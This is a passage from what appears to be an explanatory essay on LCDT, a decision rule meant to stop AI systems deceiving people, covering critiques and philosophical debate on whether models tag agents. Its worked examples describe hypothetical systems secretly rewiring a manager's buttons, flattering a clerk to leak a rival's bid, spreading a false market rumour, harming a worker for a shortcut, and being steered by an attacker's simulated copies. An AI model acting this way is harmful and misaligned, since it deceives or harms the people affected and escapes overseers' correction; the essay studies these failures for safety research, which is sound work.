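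Holtman disagreed with the word "incoherent". A causal model always produces a score, however odd the situation. He pictured this one predicting a person who mimes flying a kite, perhaps holding a rope attached to nothing. But he shared the worry that strange models produce strange decisions. The rules in a learned model come from situations that really occur, and the cuts could push them far outside those situations.

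Collman's best argument, made later in the exchange, is that two diagrams can make identical predictions about the real world but different predictions once LCDT has cut them. This could change a decision. Suppose the system earns 10 if the kite is in the air and 1 for the warmth of a fire. In the first diagram, the kite flies if it exists and the person moves it. In the second, it flies if the person moves it, because nobody can move a kite that doesn't exist. The two diagrams are equivalent before the cut.

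| | Either diagram before the cut | First diagram after the cut | Second diagram after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the kite | 6.7 | 6 | 6 |
| Burn the kite | 1 | 1 | 7 |

A system with the first diagram leaves the kite alone, while a system with the second burns it for warmth and expects the person to keep it in the air. Both diagrams are accurate and have the same tags. A learner can't work out which one to use from data about how people and kites behave, because the diagrams differ only in situations that never happen.

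Collman suggested fixing this by adding a variable to the model, directly after the system's action, for how that action changes what agents can do. LCDT would treat this variable as part of an agent, and all the action's other effects would depend on it. This removes the contradiction, but the system now predicts that its attempt to burn the kite will fail. Collman worried that it would predict the same for most of its actions and be left with almost nothing it could usefully do.

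Hubinger's acceptance is reasonable if the system only simulates and has no other way to affect its surroundings. But if the system acts in the world, the choice between the two diagrams affects safety, and the rule doesn't address that.

### Rewired buttons

LCDT stops a system from planning to change someone's decision, but not from changing what the decision does. In a commenter's example, a person chooses between two buttons while the system decides whether to swap the buttons' wiring. The system must plan as if it has no influence over which button the person presses, but it can still predict the choice and swap the wiring so that the press has the other button's effect.

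Suppose the system has sent the plain report, and the manager will press "approve" with probability 0.3 and "reject" with probability 0.7. The system can secretly swap the two buttons for a penalty of 1 point. Leaving them alone scores 0.3 × 10 = 3, and swapping them scores 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. The swap does not affect the manager's decision, so LCDT cuts no causal links and the system swaps the buttons, as it would under CDT.

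Shimi replied that he hadn't thought of this situation. He first classed it as open misbehaviour rather than deception, because the system would have no reason to hide the swap. The model supports this view, since even if the manager might notice the swap and press the other button, LCDT would cut the swap's influence on that choice too, and the system would see no benefit in concealment. An overseer who inspected the wiring during training could find the fault and correct it.

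The commenter agreed that such a system wouldn't spend effort on hiding, but had already pointed out a difficulty with correction. Each round of training removes only the swaps that developers notice. After enough rounds, overseers can't see any of the misbehaviour that remains, and the result for the manager is much the same as deception, even though the system never tried to conceal anything.

The commenter thought that a system would also have to regard itself as unable to influence the effects of other agents' decisions. A restriction that broad would make the system much less useful, because nearly any helpful change to a shared environment alters the effects of someone's decisions. Repairing a road, for example, changes the effect of a decision to drive along it.

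### Harm to agents and self-deletion

A system that ignores its influence on agents also ignores what it loses by harming them. Collman noted that under LCDT a system will accept an arbitrarily bad outcome on causal paths through agents for a tiny gain on a path without them.

Suppose a worker will finish a job worth 10 if healthy and will give up if ill. A shortcut saves the system 1 but makes the worker ill. Under CDT, the careful method scores 10 and the shortcut scores 1. With an even prior, LCDT fixes the chance that the worker finishes at one half, so the careful method scores 5, the shortcut scores 6, and the system takes the shortcut.

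Under the rule, a system still counts the worker's illness if its utility measures the worker's health directly, because that causal path doesn't pass through the worker's decision. The system disregards everything the worker would have gone on to do. But few objectives measure the wellbeing of everyone nearby, and Collman expected unacceptable behaviour for almost all goals wherever side effects on people are possible.

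His example of a system that deletes itself to free disk space has the same structure, with the later self in the worker's place. The result also depends on how someone draws the diagram. If an arrow runs directly from deletion to free space, deletion looks useful. If deletion frees space only by changing how much memory the later self occupies, and that memory use is modeled as part of the later self, LCDT cuts the path and deletion no longer looks useful.

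Hubinger again replied that such faults would show in training. Collman granted that the system wouldn't deceive anyone, but asked how developers would find a model that did the right thing in training if nearly all models behaved like this. He also thought that training such a system could itself be dangerous. For example, the overseer might learn of the fault only after the worker had fallen ill.

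Hubinger then narrowed the claim to a system that imitates HCH. Such a system can gain only by matching HCH's action, so it has no small side gains to trade against people's welfare, and it wouldn't delete itself because HCH wouldn't. Collman accepted much of this but thought it moved the problem into the simulation. He considered LCDT a useful wrapper if the simulated process is safe, but he didn't see why finding a safe process to simulate would be easier than finding a safe agent.

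### Agent-like parts inside a simulation

Even that narrower use has a problem if the system needs agents to carry out the simulation. An efficient way to compute HCH's answers might involve components that behave like agents, and Collman argued that LCDT would make the system bad at managing them.

Suppose an adjustment to one component would raise the chance of matching HCH from 0.6 to 0.9. If the component is not tagged as an agent, the system includes this improvement when it evaluates the adjustment. If the component is tagged, LCDT holds its behaviour fixed, so the system counts the computation the adjustment uses but none of the benefit. An adjustment that works partly through tagged components and partly through others is worse, because the system will calculate its effect incorrectly and may produce two conflicting estimates of the same result.

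Hubinger called this a real concern and noted that it arises from running agents internally, not from imitating an agent. LCDT would lead the system to look for ways to simulate people without creating agents. He thought this would be safer if it could be done, but conceded that it might be impossible to do efficiently. He thought the underlying difficulty was dividing the system's own decision into separate computations and knowing which of them to label as agents. Every decision theory based on CDT has some version of the problem of dividing the decision. He hoped that finite factored sets, a mathematical framework the authors were considering as a replacement for causal graphs, would help.

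Collman doubted that a better framework would be enough. A simulation that gives the same outputs as a person for every input behaves as an agent whenever the person does. The system could avoid the tag by building the simulation from parts that aren't individually agents. But a human also consists of such parts, so a model that left the simulation untagged for this reason could leave the manager untagged too. A test strict enough to protect people would also seem to tag the simulation.

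He added that a system might create agents as a side effect. He briefly considered a hierarchy of LCDT systems in which each could influence certain others, but wasn't hopeful about it. The hierarchy didn't solve the side-effect problem, because a system that disregards its influence on agents has no evident way to avoid creating them.

### Simulated copies

In the last case, the attacker is outside the system. A commenter, who credited James Lucassen with the idea, imagined an attacker who simulates 1,000 copies of an LCDT system and rewards each copy for taking some action the attacker wants. If the system can't tell whether it is the original or a copy, its action depends on which it thinks it is likely to be.

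Suppose the proper action earns a reward of 10 in the real task, and the bad actor gives each copy a reward of 1 for a different action. A system that considers itself equally likely to be any of the 1,001 expects 10/1,001, or about 0.01, from the proper action and 1,000/1,001, or almost 1, from the other, so it does what the bad actor wants. Any reward above 0.01 per copy would have been enough.

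LCDT doesn't protect against this, because the bad actor can give the reward through a simple program that checks which action the copy took. The program isn't an agent, so the rule doesn't cut any arrow. The commenter thought the same trick could undo the result in the deception problem. If someone simulated training rounds and rewarded cooperation in them, the system would have a reason to cooperate in front of a real overseer.

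The commenter suggested fixing this by giving the system better beliefs about its situation, which some kinds of trained model might already have by default, or by using a different decision theory. The attack also assumes that someone has a copy of the system and enough computing power to run it many times, and that the system takes seriously the possibility of being a simulation. These assumptions make the attack a more remote danger than a missed tag, but none of them depends on how well the system recognises agents.

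### Which failures better tags would cure

| Case | Would better tagging cure it? |
|---|---|
| Manager modelled as untagged parts | Yes, if the tag covers enough of the parts |
| Thermostat tagged as an agent | Yes |
| One variable for people and machinery | Only after splitting the variable |
| Agent-like parts in a simulation | No, a correct tag hides useful adjustments |
| Burnt kite | No, the person already has a tag |
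| Harm to a worker, self-deletion | No, the correct tag causes the failure |
| Rewired buttons | No, the system never influences the decision |
| Simulated copies | No, no agent lies between action and reward |

In three of these cases, the system would do better if it failed to tag an agent. Without a tag on the person, it would calculate as CDT does and leave the kite alone, which scores 6.7, while burning it scores 1. It would also protect the worker's health, and it would keep itself running as long as its later work was worth more than the disk space. Tagging someone as an agent stops the system from manipulating them, but it also stops the system from valuing anything that depends on what they do next. A more accurate concept of agency would make both effects more consistent.

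## Philosophical arguments on whether an accurate model must tag agents

Shimi and Hubinger hoped that a learner would tag agents without being told to. Philosophers have long debated the closely related question of whether anyone who predicts people well has to see them as agents. Their arguments give good reason to expect a learned model to have a concept of agency, but much less reason to expect it to tag agents.

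The strongest case that an accurate model must tag agents runs as follows.

1. Some systems, including people, are far cheaper to predict from their beliefs and goals than from their physical parts.
2. The regularity behind this saving is a fact about those systems, whoever is observing them.
3. A learner that has to predict well with limited memory and computing time will find the regularities that save it the most.
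4. In data about people, few regularities save more than this one.
5. The learner will therefore represent people as having beliefs and goals.
6. The same description works badly for rocks and rivers, so the learner must keep track of which things it applies to.
7. Keeping track of which things it applies to amounts to tagging them as agents.

The first two premises come from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The last two are the weakest, and they take the argument from having the concept of an agent to tagging agents in a model.

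### The regularity a physicist would miss

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. With the physical stance, the predictor uses what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. With the design stance, the predictor assumes that it will do what it was designed to do, which is how people predict what an alarm clock will do without opening it. With the intentional stance, the predictor treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act accordingly.

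Dennett imagined Martians who can predict Wall Street particle by particle without needing to think of anyone as a broker. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians foresee every movement of his fingers on the telephone. In Dennett's view, they still miss something real, which is that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market because each would also have been an order for 500 shares.

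He then compared a Martian with a human. Both overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone with someone who is bringing the boss to dinner. She tells that person to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating a huge number of physical interactions, including those that make the car slow down miles away and avoid a collision.

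This supports premises 1 and 2, but it also shows that perfect prediction doesn't require seeing people as agents. Dennett thought the Martians must have the concept of an agent, because beings that theorise and communicate must apply it to themselves, but he allowed that they might not recognise humans as agents. In the terms used here, such Martians would have the concept and predict perfectly, yet fail to tag any human as an agent.

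Ten years later, in *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. One of his examples is a picture of bars made of 900 black and white dots. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If nine dots are wrong, a sender can give the rule for the bars and then list the nine exceptions at about 10 bits each, which takes 90 bits plus the length of the rule. If a random quarter of the dots are wrong, even an efficient code for the exceptions takes about 730 bits. If half are wrong, nothing is saved. The saving shrinks gradually as errors increase, and by this test the pattern remains real until the saving reaches zero.

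Dennett applied the test to a chess player in the Game of Life, a grid in which each cell turns on or off at each step depending on how many of its eight neighbours are on. A computer built from such cells could in principle play chess against itself. Dennett quotes an estimate of about ten trillion cells for a similar machine. An observer who knows the rule for the cells can predict every one of them with certainty, so this observer's model is complete even though it has no variable for White. An observer who realises that the machine is playing chess can instead look for White's best move and predict from that, with a tiny fraction of the effort. This second method can fail if the program plays badly or stray cells break the machine.

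### What the natural abstraction hypothesis adds

Premise 3 would be more convincing if there were reason to think that different learners settle on the same regularities. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image* argues that human learning can be understood as the extraction of Dennett's patterns from sensory data, but that covers only one kind of learner. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has a broader proposal called the natural abstraction hypothesis. As *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* states it, the hypothesis makes three claims:

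- For most physical systems, the information that matters far away is much smaller than a full description of the system.
- These small summaries are the concepts that people ordinarily use.
- A wide variety of learners will arrive at roughly the same ones.

The hypothesis would imply, for agency, that most of what matters about a person at a distance is what they want and believe. A full description of someone's body would be enormous, but the owner of a shoe shop across town needs to know only whether that person wants shoes and knows where the shop is.

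The first claim would be false if measurements or detailed simulations showed that distant effects usually depend on most of a system's details. The second would be false if good summaries existed but didn't match human concepts. The third would be false if capable learners facing the same world and similar tasks kept arriving at different summaries. For agency, a counterexample to the third claim could be a model that predicts people very well but divides the world into, say, things that respond to prices and things that don't, rather than agents and non-agents.

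A learner that lacked the concept of an agent would not refute the natural abstraction hypothesis. In the comments under *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth gave the example of islanders near the equator who never use the concept of snow because they never encounter it. He claimed that natural abstractions are approximately discrete, meaning that no two are arbitrarily close together, so if two minds both have an intuitive concept of snow, it should be the same concept.

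One commenter accepted that abstractions are useful but doubted that they are unique, citing different cultures and rival schools in the social sciences. Another described how traditional Polynesian navigators track an imagined third island against the stars, an island that some anthropologists misread as an emergency refuge. These navigators and modern sailors with charts can cross the same sea, but each have great difficulty understanding the other's concepts.

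A third commenter thought convergence was more likely for "tree" than for "justice", because human instincts and history shape our idea of justice. Agency probably falls between the two. Bacteria and people pursue things regardless of what anyone thinks of them, but people's readiness to see intentions in a stalled car probably comes partly from social instinct. The same commenter added that a concept can become natural because influential agents use it. People thank, blame and sue one another on the assumption that others act on purpose, which supports Shimi and Hubinger's view that language models are likely to acquire the concept. But a model could store the concept as knowledge about how people talk, without connecting it to the variables that represent their decisions.

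Even if learners converge on the same concept of agency, it may not be a yes-or-no tag. Temperature is a discrete concept that everyone can share, but its values are continuous. If agency is like that, learners might all acquire the same scale without acquiring a tag.

### From a real pattern to a tag

Suppose a woman walks to the same café every morning through a district with ten streets, any of which may be closed. To store a separate prediction for every combination of closures, a learner would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries. With forty streets, it would need about a trillion. A learner that represents her as taking the shortest open route to the café needs one rule, and that rule also covers combinations the learner has never seen. Premises 3 and 5 are plausible here because no realistic learner could store the table for a large city.

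But the rule is still an ordinary function from closures to routes, and it need not differ from the function for water running downhill. In *True Believers*, Dennett recalls an electrician who explained that lightning always wants the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking a worse one. A learner could save memory by using the same routine for walkers, water and lightning. It would then have found a real pattern, "things that find a short route", but using that pattern as an agent tag would put lightning in the same category as the woman.

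Premise 6 is therefore true only in a weak sense. An accurate model must treat people differently from rocks, but it can do that through the calculations it applies to each, without storing a list of which things are agents. Dennett makes a similar point about thinking in *Real Patterns*. Evolution and learning can produce systems that follow sensible rules of thought without representing them explicitly, just as a bird's wing works without representing the principles of aerodynamics. He also warns against confusing the claim that belief and desire describe a real pattern in behaviour with the claim that a matching pattern exists inside the brain. Premise 7 relies on a similar leap about the inside of the predictor.

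A defender could reply that the model must treat people and rocks differently, and that this difference is the tag. But, as with the players' aims in the chess commentaries, a difference spread over the whole model doesn't show which causal links LCDT should cut.

The argument from economy also depends on how much computing power the learner has. The Martians need no shortcut, so premise 3 doesn't apply to them. No real learner can predict people in general without a shortcut, but one could come close on a narrow task, such as predicting a single click from thousands of recorded details. A more detailed model can still include the concept of an agent. Wentworth pointed out that when people discovered that wood is made of cells, they didn't conclude that there were no trees. But they already had the concept of a tree, and a learner that starts from the details may never form such a concept.

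A learner with very little computing power has the opposite problem, because it may not represent individual people at all. Dennett borrows an example from William Wimsatt, in which an insect-eating bird tracks insects one at a time, while an anteater averages over an area full of ants and so treats them as a mass, like sand. A recommender system that predicts clicks across millions of users could treat people the same way. The commenter who contrasted trees with justice made the related point that what a learner leaves out when it compresses information depends on what it values. A recommender rewarded for clicks may keep whatever predicts clicks and drop the fact that a person is making decisions.

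The case for tagging agents is strongest for learners that need to predict particular individuals in many situations but lack the resources to model each individual's parts.

### Whether agency is a natural kind

A natural kind, such as gold, is a category that reflects how the world is divided and doesn't depend on human interests. Some critics within AI safety deny that agency is a natural kind. On their view, a person is a collection of impulses, habits and rules of thumb, and "agent" is a convenient summary of how these interact. They compare this view with Derek Parfit's account of personal identity, which holds that there is no fact about whether someone is the same person beyond the facts about their body and mind. The summary works well among humans because they are alike, but it could mislead when applied to AI systems.

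These critics also think that treating agency as a natural kind encourages people to regard the perfect utility maximiser as the ideal agent and all other agents as flawed versions of it. A counterexample comes from Parfit's work. Someone may prefer being a good lawyer to being a bad one, and a good writer to a bad one, but be unable to rank law against writing. No single utility scale captures these preferences, yet the person can avoid exploitation by refusing to switch careers unless the new one is clearly better. A model that tagged only utility maximisers would not tag this person as an agent.

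One reply is that the critics' standard is too strict. W. V. Quine's looser account of natural kinds allows a category to qualify by being useful within a successful science. Biologists rely on many categories with unclear edges, and agency may be as good as those. Agency also has some basis in evolution, since any organism that can move, sense and grasp things has been selected for getting what it needs. Defenders add that the lawyer-writer example counts against a theory of rationality but not against the broader idea of an agent.

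The defenders have the stronger argument about science, but it would not help LCDT much. A biologist can describe two populations as partly separate species and keep working. LCDT must either cut an arrow or leave it in place, so it needs the strict standard that the defenders gave up.

### Frame-dependence

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that whether a system is an agent depends on a reference frame. They start from a common definition, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to what it observes in order to pursue that goal. They argue that checking each condition requires a further choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

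The boundary between an agent and its surroundings can be drawn in more than one place. In Niels Bohr's example, a stick that a person is holding may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Whether something is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer uses, and *Discovering Agents* acknowledges this as a limitation of its causal definition. Goals are even harder to pin down, because almost any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be described as wanting 20°, and a rock as wanting to roll downhill. Adaptation depends on what counts as a change. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

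Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. Their examples show that someone has to choose a frame, but they don't support the paper's stronger claim that the choice is arbitrary, because some frames predict much better than others. Dennett had already considered describing a lectern as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but everyone knew that already. The same objection applies to the rock and the broken thermostat. Dennett holds that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance, but that its success is an objective matter. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest predictive power as one possible way to select a frame.

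Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test than Dennett's, under which a system really has a pattern if a short program can interpret the system as having it. This should rule out readings in which the pattern comes from the interpreter rather than the system, such as treating a rock as a chess player by pairing its atoms with moves.

Speed depends on a frame of reference too, but police can enforce a speed limit because everyone measures speed relative to the road. LCDT has no such agreed frame. It uses whatever variables training produced. Training selects those variables for predicting data, so they may not be the ones that best separate people from their surroundings.

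### A thermostat, a company and a market

By most tests, a thermostat is barely an agent. Dennett grants it about half a dozen beliefs, but notes that it has no concept of heat and would work just as well controlling the water level in a tank. Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* discusses a "unity condition" on the intentional stance. The stance is worth adopting when it supports predictions such as "it will go after that rabbit somehow", even if each chase has its own deeper explanation. A thermostat does badly on this test because one simple mechanism explains everything it does.

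Dennett then improves the thermostat step by step, giving it an eye that can spot shivering people, an ear, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Eventually it has beliefs about this particular room, but he insists that there is "no magic moment" at which it acquires them. A yes-or-no agent tag would have to switch on at one of these steps. If it switched on when the ear was added, a system using LCDT could manipulate the device before that step but would treat the device's decisions as fixed after it.

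Replacing the tag with a number wouldn't solve this. A device that is definitely 70% an agent would get the same weight as a manager who the model is only 70% sure is an agent. The system still flattered at that weight.

A company signs contracts and pursues profit, and its customers successfully predict its behaviour on that basis, but it consists of people who also make decisions. Tagging the company as an agent does not protect those people. Suppose a system writes to a supplier and wants a clerk there to disclose a rival's bid, which is worth 10 to the system. A plain letter gets the bid with probability 0.1 and a flattering one with probability 0.4, but flattery takes effort that subtracts 1 from the score. If the model tags only the company's contract decisions, the plain letter scores 1 and the flattering one 3, so the system flatters the clerk. If the model also tags the clerk's decision,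 the system scores both letters with the same chance of disclosure, which is 0.25 under an even prior over the two letters. The plain letter then scores 2.5 and the flattering one 1.5, so the system sends the plain letter.

A market is harder to classify. In AXRP's *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, Wentworth said he had expected an efficient market to behave like a utility maximiser, because nobody can reliably extract money from it, but found that even an ideal market might not. Suppose traders together hold 100 shares each of Apple and Google, and later hold 150 of each. They might then exchange the shares one for one or two for one, depending on which trades came in between, because those trades may have shifted wealth towards people who prefer one of the stocks. The market's preferences depend on its history, so no single utility function describes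 them. A model that tagged only things with stable utility functions would not tag the market, but one that tagged anything usefully described as having goals might.

This matters if the model represents the market only as a price. Suppose the system holds 1,000 shares and can spread a false rumour that raises the price from 10 to 12. If the price isn't tagged as an agent, LCDT counts the whole gain of 2,000, and the system deceives thousands of traders its model doesn't represent. Tagging the price would remove that gain, but it would also make the system trade badly. Suppose the shares are worth 11.50 to the system and its own purchase would push the price from 10 to 12. With an even prior on whether the system buys, LCDT predicts a price of 11 and a gain of 0.50 a share, but the system would actually pay 12 and lose 0.50 a share.

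Researchers are far from settling such cases by inspection, even for bacteria. An *E. coli* cell keeps swimming while the sugar concentration rises, and when the concentration falls, the cell stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Wentworth noted that biologists describe this as gathering information and making decisions, but model it with equations for chemical reactions. Although biologists had already worked out *E. coli*'s chemistry in detail, he said on AXRP in 2022 that nobody knew the right way to get from the equations to the goals.

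### Drawing the boundary on purpose

Engineers could still choose a sharp boundary despite these arguments, as the law does when it makes someone an adult on a particular birthday, although people mature gradually. Developers could decide that LCDT must protect every human being, certain AI systems and the system's own later decisions, whether or not a thermostat is an agent. Choosing whom to protect is an ethical and practical decision, and a learner can't derive it from data about which descriptions predict best. This proposal therefore differs from relying on the model to tag agents by default.

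After choosing which things to tag as agents, developers still have to find the variables that represent them in the learned model. "Every human being" is clear enough in English, but the model may represent people as crowds or as collections of parts. Developers could find variables for individual people in an assistant that works with the same few people for months, but not in a recommender that predicts average clicks. Further training could also change the level of detail at which a model represents people and make the tags wrong, so developers would have to check them again after each round.

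## Finding agents by intervening on a system

In the report example, a causal model that contains only the manager's approval rates can't show whether the manager is a person or a machine that stamps reports by a fixed rule. If head office announced that it would audit every approved report, a person would probably approve fewer, while the machine would approve the same ones as before.

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues use this difference to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change size if the pipe were wider.

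### The mouse on the ice

Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for missing it.

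P(cheese | go right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

P(cheese | go left) = (1 − p)q + p(1 − q) = 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.30

The mouse therefore goes right. If experimenters then lower q to 0.1, the two probabilities swap, and the mouse starts going left once it has had enough trials to notice.

A model that treats "go right" as a fixed fact about the mouse wrongly predicts that the mouse will keep going right and find the cheese 30% of the time. The mouse actually goes left and finds it 70% of the time. The model was accurate before the change, and its arrows from choice to position to cheese are correct. But it lacks an arrow from the rule for placing the cheese to the mouse's policy.

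This is a stronger reason to treat agents specially than the argument from economy, because here a model that ignores agency makes false predictions. Causal machine learning commonly assumes that changing one causal mechanism leaves the others unchanged. Kenton and colleagues give the standard example of altitude and temperature. Countries differ in altitude, but the physical law relating altitude to temperature is the same everywhere. The mouse's policy violates this assumption because it depends on where the cheese tends to be. A learner that assumed independent mechanisms would therefore tend to make mistakes about agents in particular.

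Still, a learner can predict correctly without tagging agents. A learner that had watched mice under many cheese placements could treat the usual placement as an ordinary variable, learn that mice go where the cheese usually is, and so predict the switch to the left. A learner that had only seen the cheese mostly on the right would have no evidence that the extra arrow exists.

### Mechanisms and what they reveal

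*Discovering Agents* adds a second layer to the causal model to represent the missing arrow. Each ordinary variable (an "object-level variable" in the paper) gets exactly one mechanism variable. The result is a mechanised causal graph.

| Object-level variable | Its mechanism | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Direction chosen (D) | The mouse's policy | Go right |
| Position reached (X) | How slippery the ice is | p = 0.75 |
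| Cheese obtained (U) | Where the cheese tends to be | q = 0.9 |

The object-level arrows run D → X → U, and each mechanism has an arrow to its own variable. Arrows can also connect mechanisms to each other, and these may form loops, for example when two players' policies depend on each other.

An intervention on an object-level variable affects one trial, after the mouse has settled on a policy. For example, an experimenter might pick the mouse up and put it on the left. The policy stays the same because the mouse has no chance to respond. An intervention on a mechanism changes every trial, so the mouse can learn about it and adjust its policy.

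Intervening on each mechanism in turn gives the following results:

- **Ice:** If p falls from 0.75 to 0.25, going right finds the cheese only 30% of the time, so the mouse switches to the left. An arrow runs from the ice to the policy.
- **Cheese placement:** If q falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the mouse also switches. An arrow runs from the placement to the policy.
- **Policy:** If experimenters force the mouse always to go left, neither the ice nor the placement changes. No arrow runs from the policy to another mechanism.

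The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese placement, but further interventions can show that it wants only the cheese. If the experimenters hand out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, the ice no longer affects the mouse's chance of getting cheese, and the mouse stops adapting to the ice. Its position therefore mattered only as a means of getting cheese. The cheese has no effects in this model that the experimenters could remove, so the mouse can't be responding to the cheese placement for the sake of a later effect.

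Another check is to disconnect the mouse's choice from its effects. If the floor carries the mouse left or right at random, whichever way it sets off, no policy is better than any other. The mouse then stops responding even to where the cheese is placed, which shows that it had been responding because its choice affected the outcome.

An arrow from one mechanism to another is "terminal" if the second mechanism still responds to the first when the first one's variable loses its effects, but stops responding when its own variable loses its effects. In the mouse's graph, the arrow to the policy from the cheese placement is terminal and the one from the ice is not. The method therefore classifies the direction chosen as a decision and the cheese as a utility.

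### The three algorithms

Algorithm 1 turns experiments into a labelled graph.

1. Take any two variables, which may be object-level variables or mechanisms. Hold all the others fixed by intervention, vary one of the two, and draw an arrow to the other if it responds. Repeat this for every pair in both directions.
2. Check that each object-level variable has exactly one mechanism, and report an error if not.
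3. Run both checks on each arrow between mechanisms and label the terminal ones.

Algorithm 2 identifies the agents from that graph. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them, directly or through other decisions and utilities. The output is an ordinary decision diagram with labelled decisions, the kind of input LCDT needs.

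Algorithm 3 does the reverse, starting from a diagram with labelled decisions and utilities and working out which mechanisms each policy must respond to if the agent is choosing well. Kenton and colleagues prove that Algorithms 2 and 3 undo each other under their assumptions, although a mechanised graph can contain information that the decision diagram leaves out.

The experiments could take a very long time. In comments on the authors' summary of *Discovering Agents*, Kenton estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, but said he had not considered this in detail. The number of pairs of variables does grow at that rate, but before Algorithm 1 can conclude that an arrow is absent, it has to try every combination of values for the other variables. With 20 binary variables, that means 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, combinations for each pair. Faster methods exist,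 but they need further assumptions. Tom Everitt, a co-author, replied that practical algorithms were almost irrelevant because the work's main value was in clarifying concepts.

### Diagrams that misled researchers

*Discovering Agents* uses mechanised graphs to correct three earlier models, including some that Everitt had helped to write.

One is a recommender that earns its reward from predicted clicks instead of real ones. Everitt and colleagues had proposed this in *Agent Incentives* so that the recommender would gain nothing by changing users' opinions. Whether it works depends on where the predictions come from. Suppose developers fit the click predictor to past data from users whom earlier recommendations had influenced. If people then became easier to sway, the data would change, which would change the predictor and then the recommender's policy. The ordinary diagram doesn't show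 this chain, because the chain runs entirely through mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues concluded that researchers can trust incentive analysis on such diagrams only when no mechanism except a policy responds to other mechanisms.

Another correction concerns actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the best estimate. If a researcher draws the critic as the only agent and the actor's choice as an ordinary outcome, the diagram wrongly suggests that the system isn't trying to influence the world, because the critic's only objective is to estimate accurately. Paul Christiano raised this problem privately in 2019.

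Algorithm 1 finds the missing agent. The critic changes its estimates when the world starts responding differently to actions. If those estimates are held fixed, the actor does not adapt to that change, but it does adapt to changes in how its choices are scored. At this level of detail, the correct diagram therefore has two agents with different aims. The number of agents depends on the level of detail, because a coarser but also accurate diagram of the same system has only one agent, which does try to influence the world.

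The remaining case is a system whose actions a human can override. Langlois and Everitt drew the system's policy as an ordinary variable, with an arrow from the override to the policy. A reader could take this to mean that the system knows, before it acts, whether a human will override it. In the mechanised graph, the policy responds to the general rule for overrides, but no individual choice depends on whether a human overrides it.

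### What the method takes for granted

The modeller has to choose the variables before running the algorithms, and the result depends on that choice. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer and the accuracy of its readings. When the model includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and accuracy is the utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because its makers would have built it differently for another temperature scale. A system using LCDT would then treat the thermometer's design as something it couldn't influence.

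This also limits how much the method helps when a model represents the manager as a thousand parts. In his comments, Kenton expected that a coarser set of variables would still reveal whether a system contains any agency, but not necessarily which variables are decisions. LCDT can't be applied without identifying the decisions.

The proof that the algorithms recover the correct diagram also assumes that experimenters can replace any mechanism with any deterministic rule, and that every agent finds out about the change and responds optimally. These conditions are reasonable in a software simulation, but nobody can impose an arbitrary rule for how a manager's career depends on approving reports, wait for the manager to adjust fully, and then repeat this for every other rule.

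The guarantee against false tags is weaker than it sounds, because it assumes that only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows into them, which is close to assuming that false tags can't occur. Under milder conditions, Algorithm 2 still finds the decisions but may also tag variables that aren't decisions, which for LCDT is a safer error than missing a decision.

Experimenters could still fail to tag an agent, because even the milder conditions require an intervention that changes what is best for the agent. A manager who didn't mind audits would approve as many reports after the announcement as before, so the manager would look like the stamping machine. To tell them apart, experimenters would need to find something the manager cared about.

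Kenton and colleagues also describe a case in which the method misses an agent. This agent's action affects only another agent's utility, and it benefits only because the other agent adjusts to its policy. It is like someone who carries out threats for no direct benefit so that others will give way next time. The algorithm classifies this agent's action as an ordinary outcome. When a human and a robot share one utility, the algorithm makes a less serious mistake and treats them as a single agent. LCDT could still work despite this mistake, because the decisions are still tagged and LCDT cuts influence on the system's own later decisions anyway.

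Ryan Carey, who had worked with Everitt on *Agent Incentives*, agreed in a comment on *Discovering Agents* that the test works once someone has divided the variables into object-level and mechanism variables, but he saw no procedure for making that division in a physical system. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have objective answers, and thought the definition mainly showed how hard it is to identify agents.

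Everitt agreed that the formalism depends on the division, but replied that repetition provides a natural way to make it. The paper's appendix shows how, using a gambler who repeatedly picks a slot machine and sees what it pays:

1. Draw the choice and the payout for two rounds, with a mechanism for each.
2. Add arrows from the first round's choice and payout to the second round's policy, since the gambler learns from experience.
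3. Remove the first round's choice and payout from the graph. The chain from the payout rule through the first payout to the later policy becomes a direct arrow from the payout rule to the policy.
4. Merge each mechanism with its counterpart in the other round.

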